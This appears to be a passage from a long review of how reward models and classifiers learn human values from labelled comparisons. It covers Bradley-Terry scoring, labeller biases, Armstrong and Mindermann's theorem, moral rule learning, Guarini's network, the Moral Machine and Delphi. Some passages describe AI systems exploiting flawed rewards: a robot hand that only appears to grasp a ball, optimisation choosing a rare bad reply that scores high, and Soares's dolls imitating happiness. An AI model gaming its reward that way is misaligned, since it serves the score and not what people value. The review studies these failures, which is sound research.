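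The free constant does not affect a developer's choice between replies to one prompt, but it can distort comparisons across prompts, since it could be 5 for one prompt and −5 for another. *ResponseRank* (2025) similarly argues that items' scores are comparable only if similar training comparisons connect them. If labellers compare poems only with poems and medical answers only with medical answers, the data do not determine whether a good poem should outscore a good medical answer, even though the network will still score both.

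There may also be no single score that fits the labels. The log-odds of a comparison are the logarithm of the probability of choosing the first option divided by the probability of choosing the second. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that a Bradley-Terry score can reproduce the log-odds exactly only if they add up to zero around every cycle of options. If most labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the sum is positive and no score fits. Xing found a larger cyclic component than chance would produce in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers.

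Developers can fit a score to such data anyway, but the ranking may be wrong even when most labellers are right about every pair. Suppose A is the best of three replies and C the worst. Labellers choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the fitted scores rank the replies by the sum of their win rates. A's sum is 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 and B's is 0.40 + 0.88 = 1.28, so the model ranks B first. According to Xing, figures like these arise because labellers easily notice what is wrong with C when it is next to B, but tend to miss what is good about A.

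Pairwise labels can fail to show how labellers differ. Suppose half of them rank three replies A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pairwise comparison then comes out 50–50. The result would be the same if half ranked them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A, or if everyone chose at random. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise labels from a mixed population cannot identify the mix of preferences, and that identifying it requires rankings of at least three replies. In the example, such rankings would show whether B or C was usually in the middle.

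### Rewards, planners and simplicity

Labels are incomplete evidence of what the labellers value, and they may also be misleading, because people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this problem for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers from someone's behaviour the reward that the person is pursuing.

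They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives the value, to that person, of each action in each situation. The planner turns this reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and lapses. An observer sees only the behaviour, and a planner and reward function fit it if the planner, given that reward function, produces exactly that behaviour.

Their basic theorem is that every reward fits every behaviour. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. To take an everyday case, here are four accounts of someone who smokes every day:

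| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wants health but gives in to cravings | High for health, low for illness |
| Ignores rewards and smokes out of fixed habit | Zero for everything |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the smoker does, 0 for anything else |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the smoker does, 0 for anything else |

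Most people would find the top account plausible and the other three absurd, but further observation can't rule out the absurd ones because all four accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume from the start that the observer knows everything the person would do.

One would expect a preference for simple explanations to help, as it does with other no-free-lunch results. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it makes matters worse:

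1. Running a planner on its reward produces the behaviour. A program that describes any fitting pair is therefore also, with a small addition, a program for the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour.
2. Each of the three absurd pairs needs only a few lines on top of a program for the behaviour. All three are therefore close to the minimum length.
3. A sensible pair has to include much more, such as the strength of every bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A description of the person's planner would have to get such details right.
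4. A learner that prefers short programs will therefore tend to prefer an absurd pair.

A preference for simpler programs cannot even distinguish a reward from its opposite. If the sign of the reward is reversed and the planner seeks low values instead of high ones, the behaviour is unchanged and the program is hardly any longer. A system that chose the wrong pair of planner and reward could do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result that, whatever a system does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the largest possible.

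Steps 1 and 2 are close to proofs, but they rely on a "reasonable" programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest code. Step 3 is an informal argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann present its conclusion as a conjecture. They also do not conclude that other people's values are unknowable. People constantly judge what others want and where they are being irrational, and their judgements often agree. Since behaviour alone can't support these judgements, people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Two possible examples are "people usually dislike pain" and "people choose better when they are calm".

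### From behaviour to labels

Choosing between two replies is also a kind of behaviour. The labeller's values correspond to the reward, and everything between those values and the click, including attention, tiredness and false beliefs, corresponds to the planner. The basic theorem therefore applies to labels too, and any values fit any set of labels given a suitable account of the labeller's mistakes.

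Confidence is a realistic example. A labeller may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Xing's model of labelling makes the ambiguity precise:

$$\text{log-odds of choosing the first reply} = \eta + \beta \times (\text{value of first} - \text{value of second})$$

Here β measures how much attention the labeller pays to the real difference in value, and η is a pull towards one reply that has nothing to do with its value. Suppose labellers choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one 70% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.85. With β set to 1, two explanations fit exactly:

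| Explanation | Value of confident answer minus value of correct one | Pull of confidence (η) | Predicted choice of confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers value confidence | 0.85 | 0 | 70% |
| Labellers value truth but fall for confidence | −1 | 1.85 | 70% |

More labels of the same kind would only measure the 70% more precisely. Xing proves more generally that any proposed values for the replies can fit the comparisons perfectly, given some choice of pulls. A larger network doesn't help either, since both explanations make the same predictions.

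The standard Bradley-Terry model in effect assumes that η is zero, so a reward model trained on these labels will score the confident answer higher. If that assumption were true and labellers had no pulls, the majority would be right about every pair, and the labels would reveal the order of any two replies that labellers had compared.

Developers could instead give the labellers an hour and a reference library. If the labellers then chose the correct answer 90% of the time, the natural conclusion would be that they had valued truth all along. One could still argue that they value confidence and that the library confused them. Ruling this out requires the normative assumption that people's informed judgements are a better guide to their values than their hasty ones. Few people would dispute this, at least for factual questions. The theorem shows that some such assumption is necessary, but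 a fairly weak one may be enough.

Xing also distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the replies are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Labellers may split evenly between subtly dangerous advice and a far better alternative, and a standard reward model will then give the two nearly equal scores. When the labellers' attention, β, is low, the number of labels needed to tell which reply is better grows with 1/β², so halving attention quadruples the number. At zero attention, no number of labels is enough.

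### Modelling labellers and training them

If the problem is an unknown planner, researchers can try to describe it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from the robot hand that seemed to be grasping a ball but was only in front of it. A developer who knew that the evaluators thought the hand was grasping the ball could attribute their approval to grasping rather than to what the hand actually did.

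In one model, a person assigns a value to each feature of a behaviour, and the behaviour's worth is the sum of these values, weighted by how strongly each feature is present. The person's feedback follows the same formula, but with the features the person believes to be present. If developers know these beliefs, they can infer the values from the feedback.

Suppose evaluators care about honesty and politeness, and believe that every polite reply they see is also honest. They give each such reply 3 points. Honesty might be worth 3 points and politeness nothing, or the reverse, so the feedback doesn't determine the worth of a polite but dishonest reply. If the evaluators also see one reply that they believe is polite but dishonest, and give it 1 point, then politeness must be worth 1 and honesty 2. Lang and Forré prove more generally that feedback determines the worth of all possible behaviour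 if the combinations of features that evaluators believe they have seen span all the combinations that can occur.

This requires a lot of domain knowledge, because developers must know which features people care about and what people believe in each case. Lang and Forré therefore relax the requirement. A belief model may be good enough if it can represent every set of values and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large pretrained networks. Their work is theoretical, and their main results assume that people give numerical scores instead of comparisons.

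How much an observer can infer from a person's choices also depends on how rational the observer assumes the person to be. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a new user of a film service. If the observer assumes only that the person's choices become nearly as good, on average, as always choosing the best option, the observer can learn which option is best but not how much the others are worth. A stronger assumption is that the person chooses each option with a probability that rises exponentially with its estimated value, and that these estimates converge on the true values. The observer can then recover the values of all the options, once their total is fixed, from how often the person chooses each one. These values will be wrong if people do not choose this way.

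Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to address the mismatch by changing the labellers. People compared short clips of a vehicle in a simple game, where each move lost 1 point, a coin earned 1 and the goal earned 50. One clip might show the vehicle collecting a coin while heading away from the goal, and another the vehicle driving straight towards the goal without earning anything yet. One model of preferences predicts that people favour the clip with more points, while another predicts that they favour the clip with better decisions.

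The researchers tried to make people's choices follow whichever model the learning algorithm assumed. Showing people the relevant calculation for each clip worked well for both models, as did training them beforehand. Changing only the wording of the question helped in some settings but not others. When people had to apply their training to a new task, their choices did not follow one of the two models at all, possibly because of fatigue.

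The researchers could check whether people were following the intended model because the game had a known reward, but nobody has such a reward for cruelty. Developers could still train labellers to check facts before judging, but they would have to decide for themselves what makes a judgement of cruelty good.

### Small average errors and large losses

Even if the labels reflect exactly what people value, a reward model will make some errors, and the average error can be a poor measure of the damage they do. Suppose replies are worth between 0 and 1, and the best is worth 0.9. A reward model scores every reply correctly except one, which is worth 0 but gets a score of 1. A system that picks the highest-scoring reply would choose this one and lose 0.9 in value. Yet the reply makes up only 1 in 10,000 of the data, so the average error is 0.0001, and a test on 1,000 randomly chosen replies would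 miss it about nine times in ten.

A system that fully optimises the score will give the bad reply every time and earn 0 instead of 0.9. With weaker optimisation, the risk depends on how hard the system searches. Best-of-N sampling with 100 candidates has a 1% chance of including the bad reply, but with 10,000 candidates the chance is 63%. The penalty Ouyang's team imposed on drift from the original model limits this loss. If it kept the probability of the bad reply below 1%, for example, the loss from that reply would be below 0.01.

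The theorem by Fluri and colleagues in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* covers the general case. How low the average error must be to guarantee low regret depends on the task and the source of data. Whatever level a developer fixes in advance, there are realistic sources of data for which a reward model can meet it and still lead to high regret. In the example, an average error below 0.00009 would rule out the mistake, because raising the score of that reply from 0 to 0.9 adds that much by itself. If the reply made up one in a billion of the data, the threshold would be 100,000 times lower. Particular pieces of text are often far rarer than that. A 100-word reply in which each word had an even chance of coming next has a probability of about 1 in 10^30.

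No test set could measure an error that small, so the guarantee is of little use for open-ended text unless something else limits where the errors can be. The theorem shows only that a low average error cannot rule out such errors, not that a trained network will make them. Researchers have measured how often learned scores fail under optimisation in practice.

### When labels are enough

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives guarantees for learning from comparisons when the data follow a Bradley-Terry model and the learner can represent the correct scores. With unlimited data, minimising the usual loss then gives the correct probability for practically every pair of the kind that occurs in the data. With limited data, the error depends on how far apart the options' scores are and how well the comparisons connect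 the options. If the data do not follow the model, training finds the closest approximation to the preferences, giving most weight to the pairs that occur most often.

In a common set-up, a developer generates one "good" and one "bad" reply to each prompt independently from two sources. The results show that the learned score is then the logarithm of how many times as likely a reply is to come from the good source as from the bad one. A reply that is four times as likely to come from the good source scores log 4, or about 1.39. If the good source also writes longer replies, length will raise the score. The score reflects whatever separates the two sources, which may not be the concept the developer had in mind.

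For labels on single cases, a bound that Goldblum and colleagues discuss links the number of labels to the complexity of the rule. With probability 1 − δ, the error rate on new cases exceeds the error rate on the training cases by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where n is the number of labels and K is the length in bits of a program for the learned rule. For a rule of 1,000 bits, 10,000 labels guarantee with 95% confidence that the gap is at most 19 percentage points, and 100,000 labels reduce this to 6. The learner doesn't need to know anything about values. The bound does require the new cases to come from the same source as the labelled ones, and it is weak for rules with long descriptions. If cruelty has a pattern as sprawling as Jackson, Pettit and Smith allow, K could be very large.

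### How people learn moral rules from few examples

People seem to manage with far fewer labels. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) explains part of this ability with Bayesian learning, in which a learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis and adjusts it according to how well the hypothesis predicts the evidence. The explanation relies on the size principle, which is that when several hypotheses fit the examples, the one that covers the fewest cases gains the most support.

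Suppose there are eight ways a child could be at fault for a broken vase. In four of them the child breaks it, and in the other four the child fails to stop it from breaking. A narrow rule forbids only the first four, and a wide rule forbids all eight. A newcomer sees three violations, drawn at random with repeats allowed, and in all three a child breaks the vase. The probability of these particular examples is (1/4)³ = 1/64 under the narrow rule and (1/8)³ = 1/512 under the wide rule. The evidence therefore favours the narrow rule by 8 to 1. A newcomer who thought the two rules equally likely at first should now be 89% sure of the narrow one, even though nobody has said that failing to save a vase is allowed.

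Nichols and colleagues argue that this is how children could come to read moral rules as forbidding certain acts, rather than as requiring everyone to minimise bad outcomes. The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes experimental results consistent with this. Participants who had seen only violations in which someone caused an outcome did not apply the rule to people who failed to prevent it, whereas those whose examples included omissions did.

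The 8-to-1 odds apply only if somebody draws the examples from among the violations. If a developer instead picks cases without regard to the rule and asks labellers to judge them, breaking a vase is certain to be labelled a "violation" under both rules, so three such labels leave the odds at 1 to 1. Reward models usually learn from labels of this second kind. They also receive negative labels, which can rule out the wide rule directly, but only if the developer happened to include cases of failing to save a vase.

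In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) tested the principle on 480 adults, who learned about an island with two invented groups. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. Participants saw four ribbon-wearers from one group, each with the comment "This is against the rule", and judged whether other islanders were also breaking it. They applied the rule to the other group 28% of the time when the four came from a group that made up 20% of the island, and 48% of the time when that group made up 80%. Children aged seven and eight were similarly sensitive to group size, but five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone.

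The adults' answers shifted in the direction the principle predicts, but by much less. In the 20% condition, the narrow rule covers a fifth as many ribbon-wearers as the wide one, so four examples should favour it by 5⁴, or 625 to 1. But only about half of the usable responses limited the rule to the group in the examples. Partington and colleagues infer that people may start with a bias towards rules that apply to everyone.

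Other results suggest that people bring prior expectations. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, note that a single example was enough for participants to infer that a rule forbade an act and not merely an outcome. In the vase case, one example would give odds of only 2 to 1. Their explanation is that most rules people meet are about acts, so people learn to expect the same of the next rule. Such an expectation is domain knowledge, even if people originally learned it from examples. The size principle also requires a list of candidate rules, and a learner without the distinction between causing and allowing could not list either rule about the vase.

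In *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023), the philosopher Joshua May objects that many ordinary wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays, so a theory of moral learning must explain both wide and narrow rules. He also objects that the evidence in these models is mostly what parents or society treat as a violation, which may be a poor guide to ethics. He thinks many Americans changed their minds about homosexuality because they loved a gay relative and noticed inconsistencies in their views. *Learning social rules* makes a related distinction between learning a rule and understanding its purpose. People who understand the purpose can notice when the rule fails to serve it. A learner that only fits labels has no basis for departing from them, even if it generalises well.

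### Soares's two problems

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes what could happen if a very capable system learned what to pursue from labelled outcomes. Suppose the training data contain real cases of happy people, rated high, and real cases of suffering, rated low. The simplest rule that fits the data might be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable, and the system might then build mechanical dolls that imitate happiness. The developers could easily have left such dolls out of the data, because hardly anyone would think to label them.

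Optimisation makes such gaps dangerous. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that a system optimising some variables will often push the others to extreme values. If the rating depends on smiles and not on whether there is a mind behind them, the system can sacrifice minds for more smiles.

A safe learner would notice that none of its labels separate happy people from happy-looking dolls, and would ask which ones matter. Soares calls this ambiguity identification. But the labels also leave countless other questions open. A system might spend weeks asking about wind patterns and elevation, and its operators might lose interest before it asked whether brains matter. To ask the important questions first, it needs some idea of what people are likely to care about. Soares suggests studying how people learn concepts from sparse data, and notes that a system with a good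 model of humans might already contain this information. Its designers would still have to make it use that knowledge when it rates outcomes.

The other problem Soares describes arises when the learner's model of the world changes. Suppose programmers want a system to make diamond. They label outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and write a tool that finds the atoms in the system's model of physics. Later the system develops a better model, made of protons, neutrons and electrons, in which nothing is marked as an atom. The tool now finds no carbon, so the system becomes indifferent between almost all outcomes. People can see that a nucleus with six protons is carbon, but the system needs some method for making that connection. Soares calls this problem ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of basic things in a model of the world. One possibility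 he raises is for the system to return to the original data whenever its model improves and work out again what the labels referred to.

Returning to the labelled data may not settle what a concept means if a new picture of the world separates things that used to go together. Before mechanical ventilators, a person whose brain had permanently stopped working soon lost their heartbeat too, so doctors had little need to ask which loss made someone dead. Ventilators could keep the heart beating after the brain had died. Hospital records from 1900 that label patients "alive" or "dead" fit either definition of death almost equally well, and doctors and lawmakers eventually had to choose between them.

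## Experiments that train classifiers on labelled moral cases

Researchers can test how much a network can learn from labels by training it on moral verdicts and then testing it on cases it has not seen. Most of these networks are classifiers, which sort cases into categories or predict a choice, and their designers did not build them to supply rewards. But like reward models, they have to generalize from verdicts on some cases to verdicts on the rest. In the earliest experiments, the designers decided almost everything about how to describe a case, while later designers left more of this to the network.

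### Jack, Jill and 24 hidden units

Marcello Guarini built a small neural network, the Moral Case Classifier, to test Dancy's suggestion that neural networks could learn right from wrong without moral principles. Guarini analysed it in *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013).

In every case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. The description can add motives from a list of six and consequences from a list of eight. In examples from Guarini (2013), *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, Jill may not kill Jack to make money, but she may kill him in self-defence and to defend the innocent, if this saves many innocent lives. With at most one motive and one consequence, there are 2 × 2 × 7 × 9 = 252 possible cases, and allowing several of each gives many more.

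The network receives a case one phrase at a time. Each phrase is a fixed pattern of numbers across eight input units, so the network doesn't need to process English. Its 24 hidden units combine each new phrase with a copy of their own previous values, which works as a short-term memory of the case so far. A single output unit should end up at 1 if the act is permissible and at −1 if it is not.

Guarini trained networks in two ways. In one, the network got a verdict only at the end of each case. In the other, called subcase training, it got verdicts along the way. For example, "Jill kills Jack" would be labelled impermissible, and the verdict would change once "in self-defence" followed. Subcase training was always faster, and some networks learned the cases only with its help. The intermediate verdicts are a sizeable hint from the designer, because they indicate which part of a case mattered,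 which a single verdict on the whole case does not.

Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267. The paper gives no overall error rate but reports the network's results on a contested group of cases. In the training set, letting someone die to escape an imposed burden was labelled permissible, and killing for the same purpose was labelled impermissible. After training on four cases of each kind, the network gave the matching verdict on all 33 test cases of each kind. It also classified "Jack kills Jill", with no motive or consequence, as impermissible. Guarini notes that the network never trained directly on such bare cases, although subcase training would have included those words as a step towards longer cases.

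### A similarity space nobody asked for

The values of the 24 hidden units at the end of a case place it at a point in a 24-dimensional space. Guarini gave the network no information about which cases resembled one another, but after training, the permissible and impermissible cases lay on opposite sides along the direction in which the cases varied most. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents moved a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence, relief of extreme suffering and freedom from an imposed burden moved it towards the permissible end.

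In one case, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, which spares her nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. Guarini designed this case to resemble abortion after rape, and the network classified it as impermissible, as it was trained to do. Yet its hidden-unit values were unexpectedly closer to those of the permissible cases, on a measure that accounts for how widely each group is spread. According to Guarini, freedom outweighed killing in the connections leading to the hidden units, but the connections from there to the output reversed the balance.

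Guarini compares this with the effect of a thought experiment by the philosopher Judith Thomson, in which someone wakes up connected to a violinist who will die if disconnected. Many people think it is permissible to disconnect, and some who had opposed abortion after rape changed their minds when they noticed that the two cases were similar. If people store cases in something like the network's space, they could sense that two cases are alike even while judging them differently.

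The main conclusion is about how the network combines reasons. A contributory reason always favours the same verdict, though other reasons may outweigh it and, in the version Guarini defends, context may change its strength. To test whether killing and freedom from a burden were contributory reasons in this sense, Guarini replaced the word "kills" with a pattern the network had never seen. With freedom from a burden as the only remaining reason, the network output "permissible". Since killing alone gave "impermissible", the two reasons seemed to favour opposite verdicts.

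A thorough holist could reply that killing and freedom act separately when they occur apart, but as an indivisible whole when they occur together. Guarini answers that this doesn't explain the layout of the space, in which killing and freedom each shift a case in a consistent direction. Guarini also argues that if features had no usual direction, a learner could carry nothing over from old cases to new ones and would have to memorise each verdict. Dancy's view is more moderate because it allows features a default direction that context can reverse. Guarini's objections to it rest more on people's intuitions about cases than on the network.

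The network is weak evidence about moral reasons in general. Guarini had already divided each case into phrases and set the verdicts, so one would roughly expect the network to tend to add up the phrases' contributions. The phrases also included "revenge", "self-defence" and "innocents", terms that people already use to judge conduct, so the network never had to recognise revenge in a description of what someone did. Its success therefore does not refute defenders of shapelessness, who deny that permissible acts share a pattern that can be described in non-evaluative terms.

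Guarini calls the model "toy-like" and describes a case it could not handle. Rape and enslavement both seriously violate a person's autonomy, but their descriptions may share no phrases, so the classifier would have no way to connect them. A person who learns the concept of autonomy may see the connection at once, whereas the network would need a new input for autonomy and further training. Guarini suggests that another system might first extract such features from a description, but that system would have to do the difficult part of the learning.

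*Order Effects, Moral Cognition, and Intelligence* (Guarini and Benko, 2016) compared two networks that classify moral cases. The order of the information could change one network's verdicts but not the other's. This sensitivity to order is a defect, since the same facts should get the same verdict in any order. But the order-sensitive network had advantages in learning and handled noise better.

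### Twelve million decisions about a driverless car

A much larger experiment used data from the Moral Machine, an online game in which players decide whom a driverless car should spare. Players in more than 200 countries had made about 40 million decisions. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) used the 12,478,340 decisions in which an empty car had to hit pedestrians on either the left or the right. It tested how well models with built-in moral ideas could predict these choices, compared with a neural network that had none.

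The simpler models calculate a value for each side of the road by adding up the values of the characters on it, such as a girl, a male doctor or a dog. They then use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the two totals into a probability of saving the left side. One version adds two moral principles, a penalty for crossing illegally and a penalty for sides that the car can spare only by swerving. The models learn the sizes of the values and penalties during training.

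The neural network had three hidden layers of 32 units each and received 42 inputs. Forty of them recorded which of 20 kinds of character were on each side, and the other two recorded the position of the car and the state of the crossing signal. The researchers trained every model on 80% of the decisions and tested it on the rest:

| Model | What the researchers built in | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
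| Equal weight | Every character has the same value | 57.1% |
| Animals versus people | One value for all humans, another for all animals | 63.0% |
| Utilitarian | A separate value for each kind of character | 73.2% |
| Expanded | Separate values and two moral principles | 76.3% |
| Expanded, with problem types | The same, and six types of dilemma | 77.1% |
| Neural network | Only the choice of 42 inputs | 77.4% |

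Players disagreed with one another, so an accuracy of 77% does not mean that the network misunderstood a quarter of the dilemmas. In one dilemma, the car could stay on course and hit a pregnant woman who was crossing illegally, or swerve and hit a cat that was crossing legally. Players saved the woman 77.9% of the time, so even a perfect model of the players could predict only 77.9% of the individual choices in that dilemma. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra also reached 77% on Moral Machine data with a small network of a different design, as one would expect if disagreement among players sets the limit.

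The same dilemma shows how built-in principles can lead to wrong predictions. The expanded model had learned large penalties for crossing illegally and for making the car swerve. It added both to the woman's side and predicted that only 41.1% of players would save her, while the neural network predicted 79.7%. Agrawal and colleagues grouped the dilemmas where the network did much better by what they had in common. In dilemmas between humans and animals, players mostly ignored the traffic signals and saved the humans. When the two sides differed mainly in age, players similarly favoured the young.

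These groups were among the six types that the game's creators had used to construct dilemmas: humans or animals, old or young, more or fewer, fat or fit, male or female, and high or low status. Players were not told the types. When the researchers added all six to the expanded model, its accuracy rose to 77.1%, nearly closing the gap.

The benefit of domain knowledge depended on the number of decisions in the training data. With as much data as a large laboratory study would collect, the models with built-in principles predicted better than the network. The network overtook them only once it had more than about 100,000 decisions. Giving the network the six problem types helped when data were scarce but made no difference when they were plentiful, so with enough data it must have learned something equivalent. In this domain, prior knowledge mostly reduced the number of labels needed. With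 enough labels, the built-in principles became a slight handicap because they did not quite match how people judge.

The simpler models had built-in assumptions that are easy to miss. For example, the expanded model gives a girl the same value on either side of the road. The network had separate inputs for a girl on the left and a girl on the right, so it had to learn from the decisions that the side made no difference. This probably explains part of its slow start.

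The researchers were still finding exceptions when they stopped. Players strongly favoured humans over animals, but not when all the humans were criminals, and their reluctance to make the car swerve mattered more in some types of dilemma than in others. Each exception could be added to the simple model as another feature. This resembles trying to define "game" by adding one alternative after another, except that the new features were improving accuracy less and less.

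The network still relied on some human moral knowledge, because people chose its 42 inputs. These specified everything that distinguished one dilemma from another, but only because the game's creators had decided what could vary. For example, no pedestrian was the player's sister or had run into the road to save somebody else. A network that received raw video of real accidents would have to learn to consider details such as the number of people and ignore others such as the colour of their coats.

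The inputs are less evaluative than Guarini's, though. "Girl", "dog" and "crossing on red" are mostly descriptive terms, although "criminal" is not. The network's success is therefore some evidence that people follow a descriptive pattern when they make these choices. It is not evidence of a pattern in everything people call wrong, and the choices may be poor guides to what ought to happen.

### ETHICS and Delphi

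Large pretrained language models let researchers drop the fixed list of inputs and describe cases in ordinary sentences. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues did this with the ETHICS dataset, released in 2020. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a collection of clear-cut scenarios labelled ethical or unethical under one of five approaches to ethics. Hendrycks's team trained language models on these labels, including labels for ordinary moral judgement. Using only clear-cut scenarios makes the labels more reliable but leaves out the disputed cases on which candidate rules are most likely to differ.

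The best-known system of this kind is Delphi, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) presented in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contained 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, including about 1.5 million from the earlier Social Chemistry collection and about 21,000 from ETHICS. Delphi answered questions with a yes or no, or with a short verdict such as "it's rude".

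The team reported that Delphi's verdicts matched the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of Norm Bank cases it had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-3, without training on the Norm Bank, matched them on 60.2%. Many of Delphi's answers also depended on context. It judged that mowing the lawn late at night was rude, but okay for someone living in the middle of nowhere. It judged that killing a bear was wrong, killing one to save a child was okay, and killing one to please a child was wrong. A rule based only on the words "killing a bear" could not have produced all three verdicts.

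The public could question Delphi on a website and soon found failures. According to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Can a Machine Learn Morality?*, the psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked about killing one person to save others. Delphi's answer was no for saving one person, yes for saving 100, and no for saving 101. No sensible view of the value of lives would allow killing one person to save 100 but not to save 101, which suggests that the verdicts depended partly on the particular number in the question.

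The Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors to the website also easily got racist and sexist verdicts from Delphi, and within days the site carried a disclaimer. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Jiang's team acknowledged Delphi had trouble with acts that may be illegal. The team stressed that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light.

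Delphi could fail on these questions and still reach 92.8% accuracy because the held-out cases came from the same collections as the training cases, whereas visitors to the website were looking for questions Delphi would get wrong. The score measures accuracy on the kinds of situations people had contributed to the Norm Bank, and few contributors would have thought to ask about saving 101 people.

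### The critics and the reply

Talat and colleagues objected to predicting moral verdicts from text at all. Some of their objections concern what the labels recorded. Delphi's verdict that drinking soy milk is bad for someone allergic to soy is health advice. Its verdict was "You shouldn't" both for drinking coffee if you are Mormon, which is a religious matter, and for drinking coffee if you are pregnant, which is a medical one. A learner trained on such labels may learn what people advise against in general, instead of a concept of moral wrongness.

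They also doubted that short descriptions could represent situations adequately. Much of the source text came from Reddit, and a typical entry, such as "stealing money if you are bored", has no named person or background. Some phrases are ambiguous. In "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", the cheeseburger could be the weapon or something the victim has. Nobody knows what a representative sample of moral situations would look like, so it is hard to generalize from a high score on one sample.

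Other objections apply however accurate the system is. Talat and colleagues argued that Delphi could at best reproduce the judgements its labellers held when they labelled the data. Most of the labellers for whom information existed were white Americans. In the paper's view, ethics develops through debate and dissent from accepted norms, which an average of present opinions cannot replace. Talat and colleagues also rejected the claim that Delphi merely described people's morality, arguing that a system that answers "it's wrong" to a question is issuing a moral judgement, whatever its designers intend. They worried, too, that such a system could not be held responsible for its verdicts.

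*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a revised account published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, describes Delphi as a system trained to predict the moral judgements of participants in the United States. It states that releasing the Norm Bank does not mean endorsing its contents. The team defends the broad mixture of labels by citing psychologists who think there is no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions. That is a reasonable defence of including etiquette, but it doesn't explain why an allergy belongs in the data.

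Jiang and colleagues also defend learning from cases instead of rules. Rules can conflict without providing a way to settle the conflict, as when a lie would protect a loved one's feelings. Designers who write rules also have to rely more on their own values than those who collect other people's judgements. The team traces the approach to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 finding the patterns in people's morality by collecting their judgements on many cases. Rawls later added that principles of justice should also correct those judgements. The team accepts that Delphi needs a similar correction, because a system that learns only from a crowd will also learn the crowd's prejudices.

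This reply concedes much of what Talat and colleagues said about authority, but the dispute mostly doesn't address whether a system can learn value concepts from labelled examples. A system could predict a community's verdicts perfectly and still have no claim to be right about ethics. Only the objections about missing context and mixed labels bear on learnability, since both problems make it harder to tell which concept the system has learned.

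The journal version adds comparisons with newer models, though these are now years out of date too. Without examples in its prompt, GPT-4 matched the labels 79.5% of the time. The team takes the gap between this and Delphi's 92.8% as evidence that general training does not fully teach a model to predict moral judgements. However, adding some examples to GPT-3's prompt raised its score from 60.2% to 82.8%, above GPT-4's score without examples. A few examples can hardly have taught GPT-3 much about morality, so they more likely showed it what kind of answer the labels contained. Part of Delphi's lead over GPT-4 may have the same explanation.

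The variety of the training cases mattered as well as their number. A model trained only on simple descriptions of acts, such as "speaking", has no evidence about which contexts change the verdict. In one comparison, the team trained Delphi either on simple descriptions alone or on a mixture that included fuller ones, such as "speaking loudly in a library". Accuracy was 89.7% with the mixture and 87.1% with the simple descriptions, even though the mixed set was a seventh of the size.

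### Moral categories and sentiment

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, give a reason success on moral text may depend heavily on close matches in the training data. They compared two tasks for BERT, a small language model from 2018. One was to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative in sentiment. The other was to name the moral foundation behind a situation, the basic value at stake, such as fairness or respect for authority.

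Wording is a good clue to sentiment, since unfavourable sentences tend to contain unfavourable words. It is a weaker clue to moral foundations, which often group situations that have little vocabulary in common. For example, "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" are both labelled as subverting authority. Liu and colleagues argue that a language model learns which expressions occur in similar contexts, so it initially represents these two sentences as dissimilar and has to learn to group them, contrary to its earlier training. They call this the pragmatic dilemma, because the moral point of a sentence depends on its use in a situation as well as on its wording.

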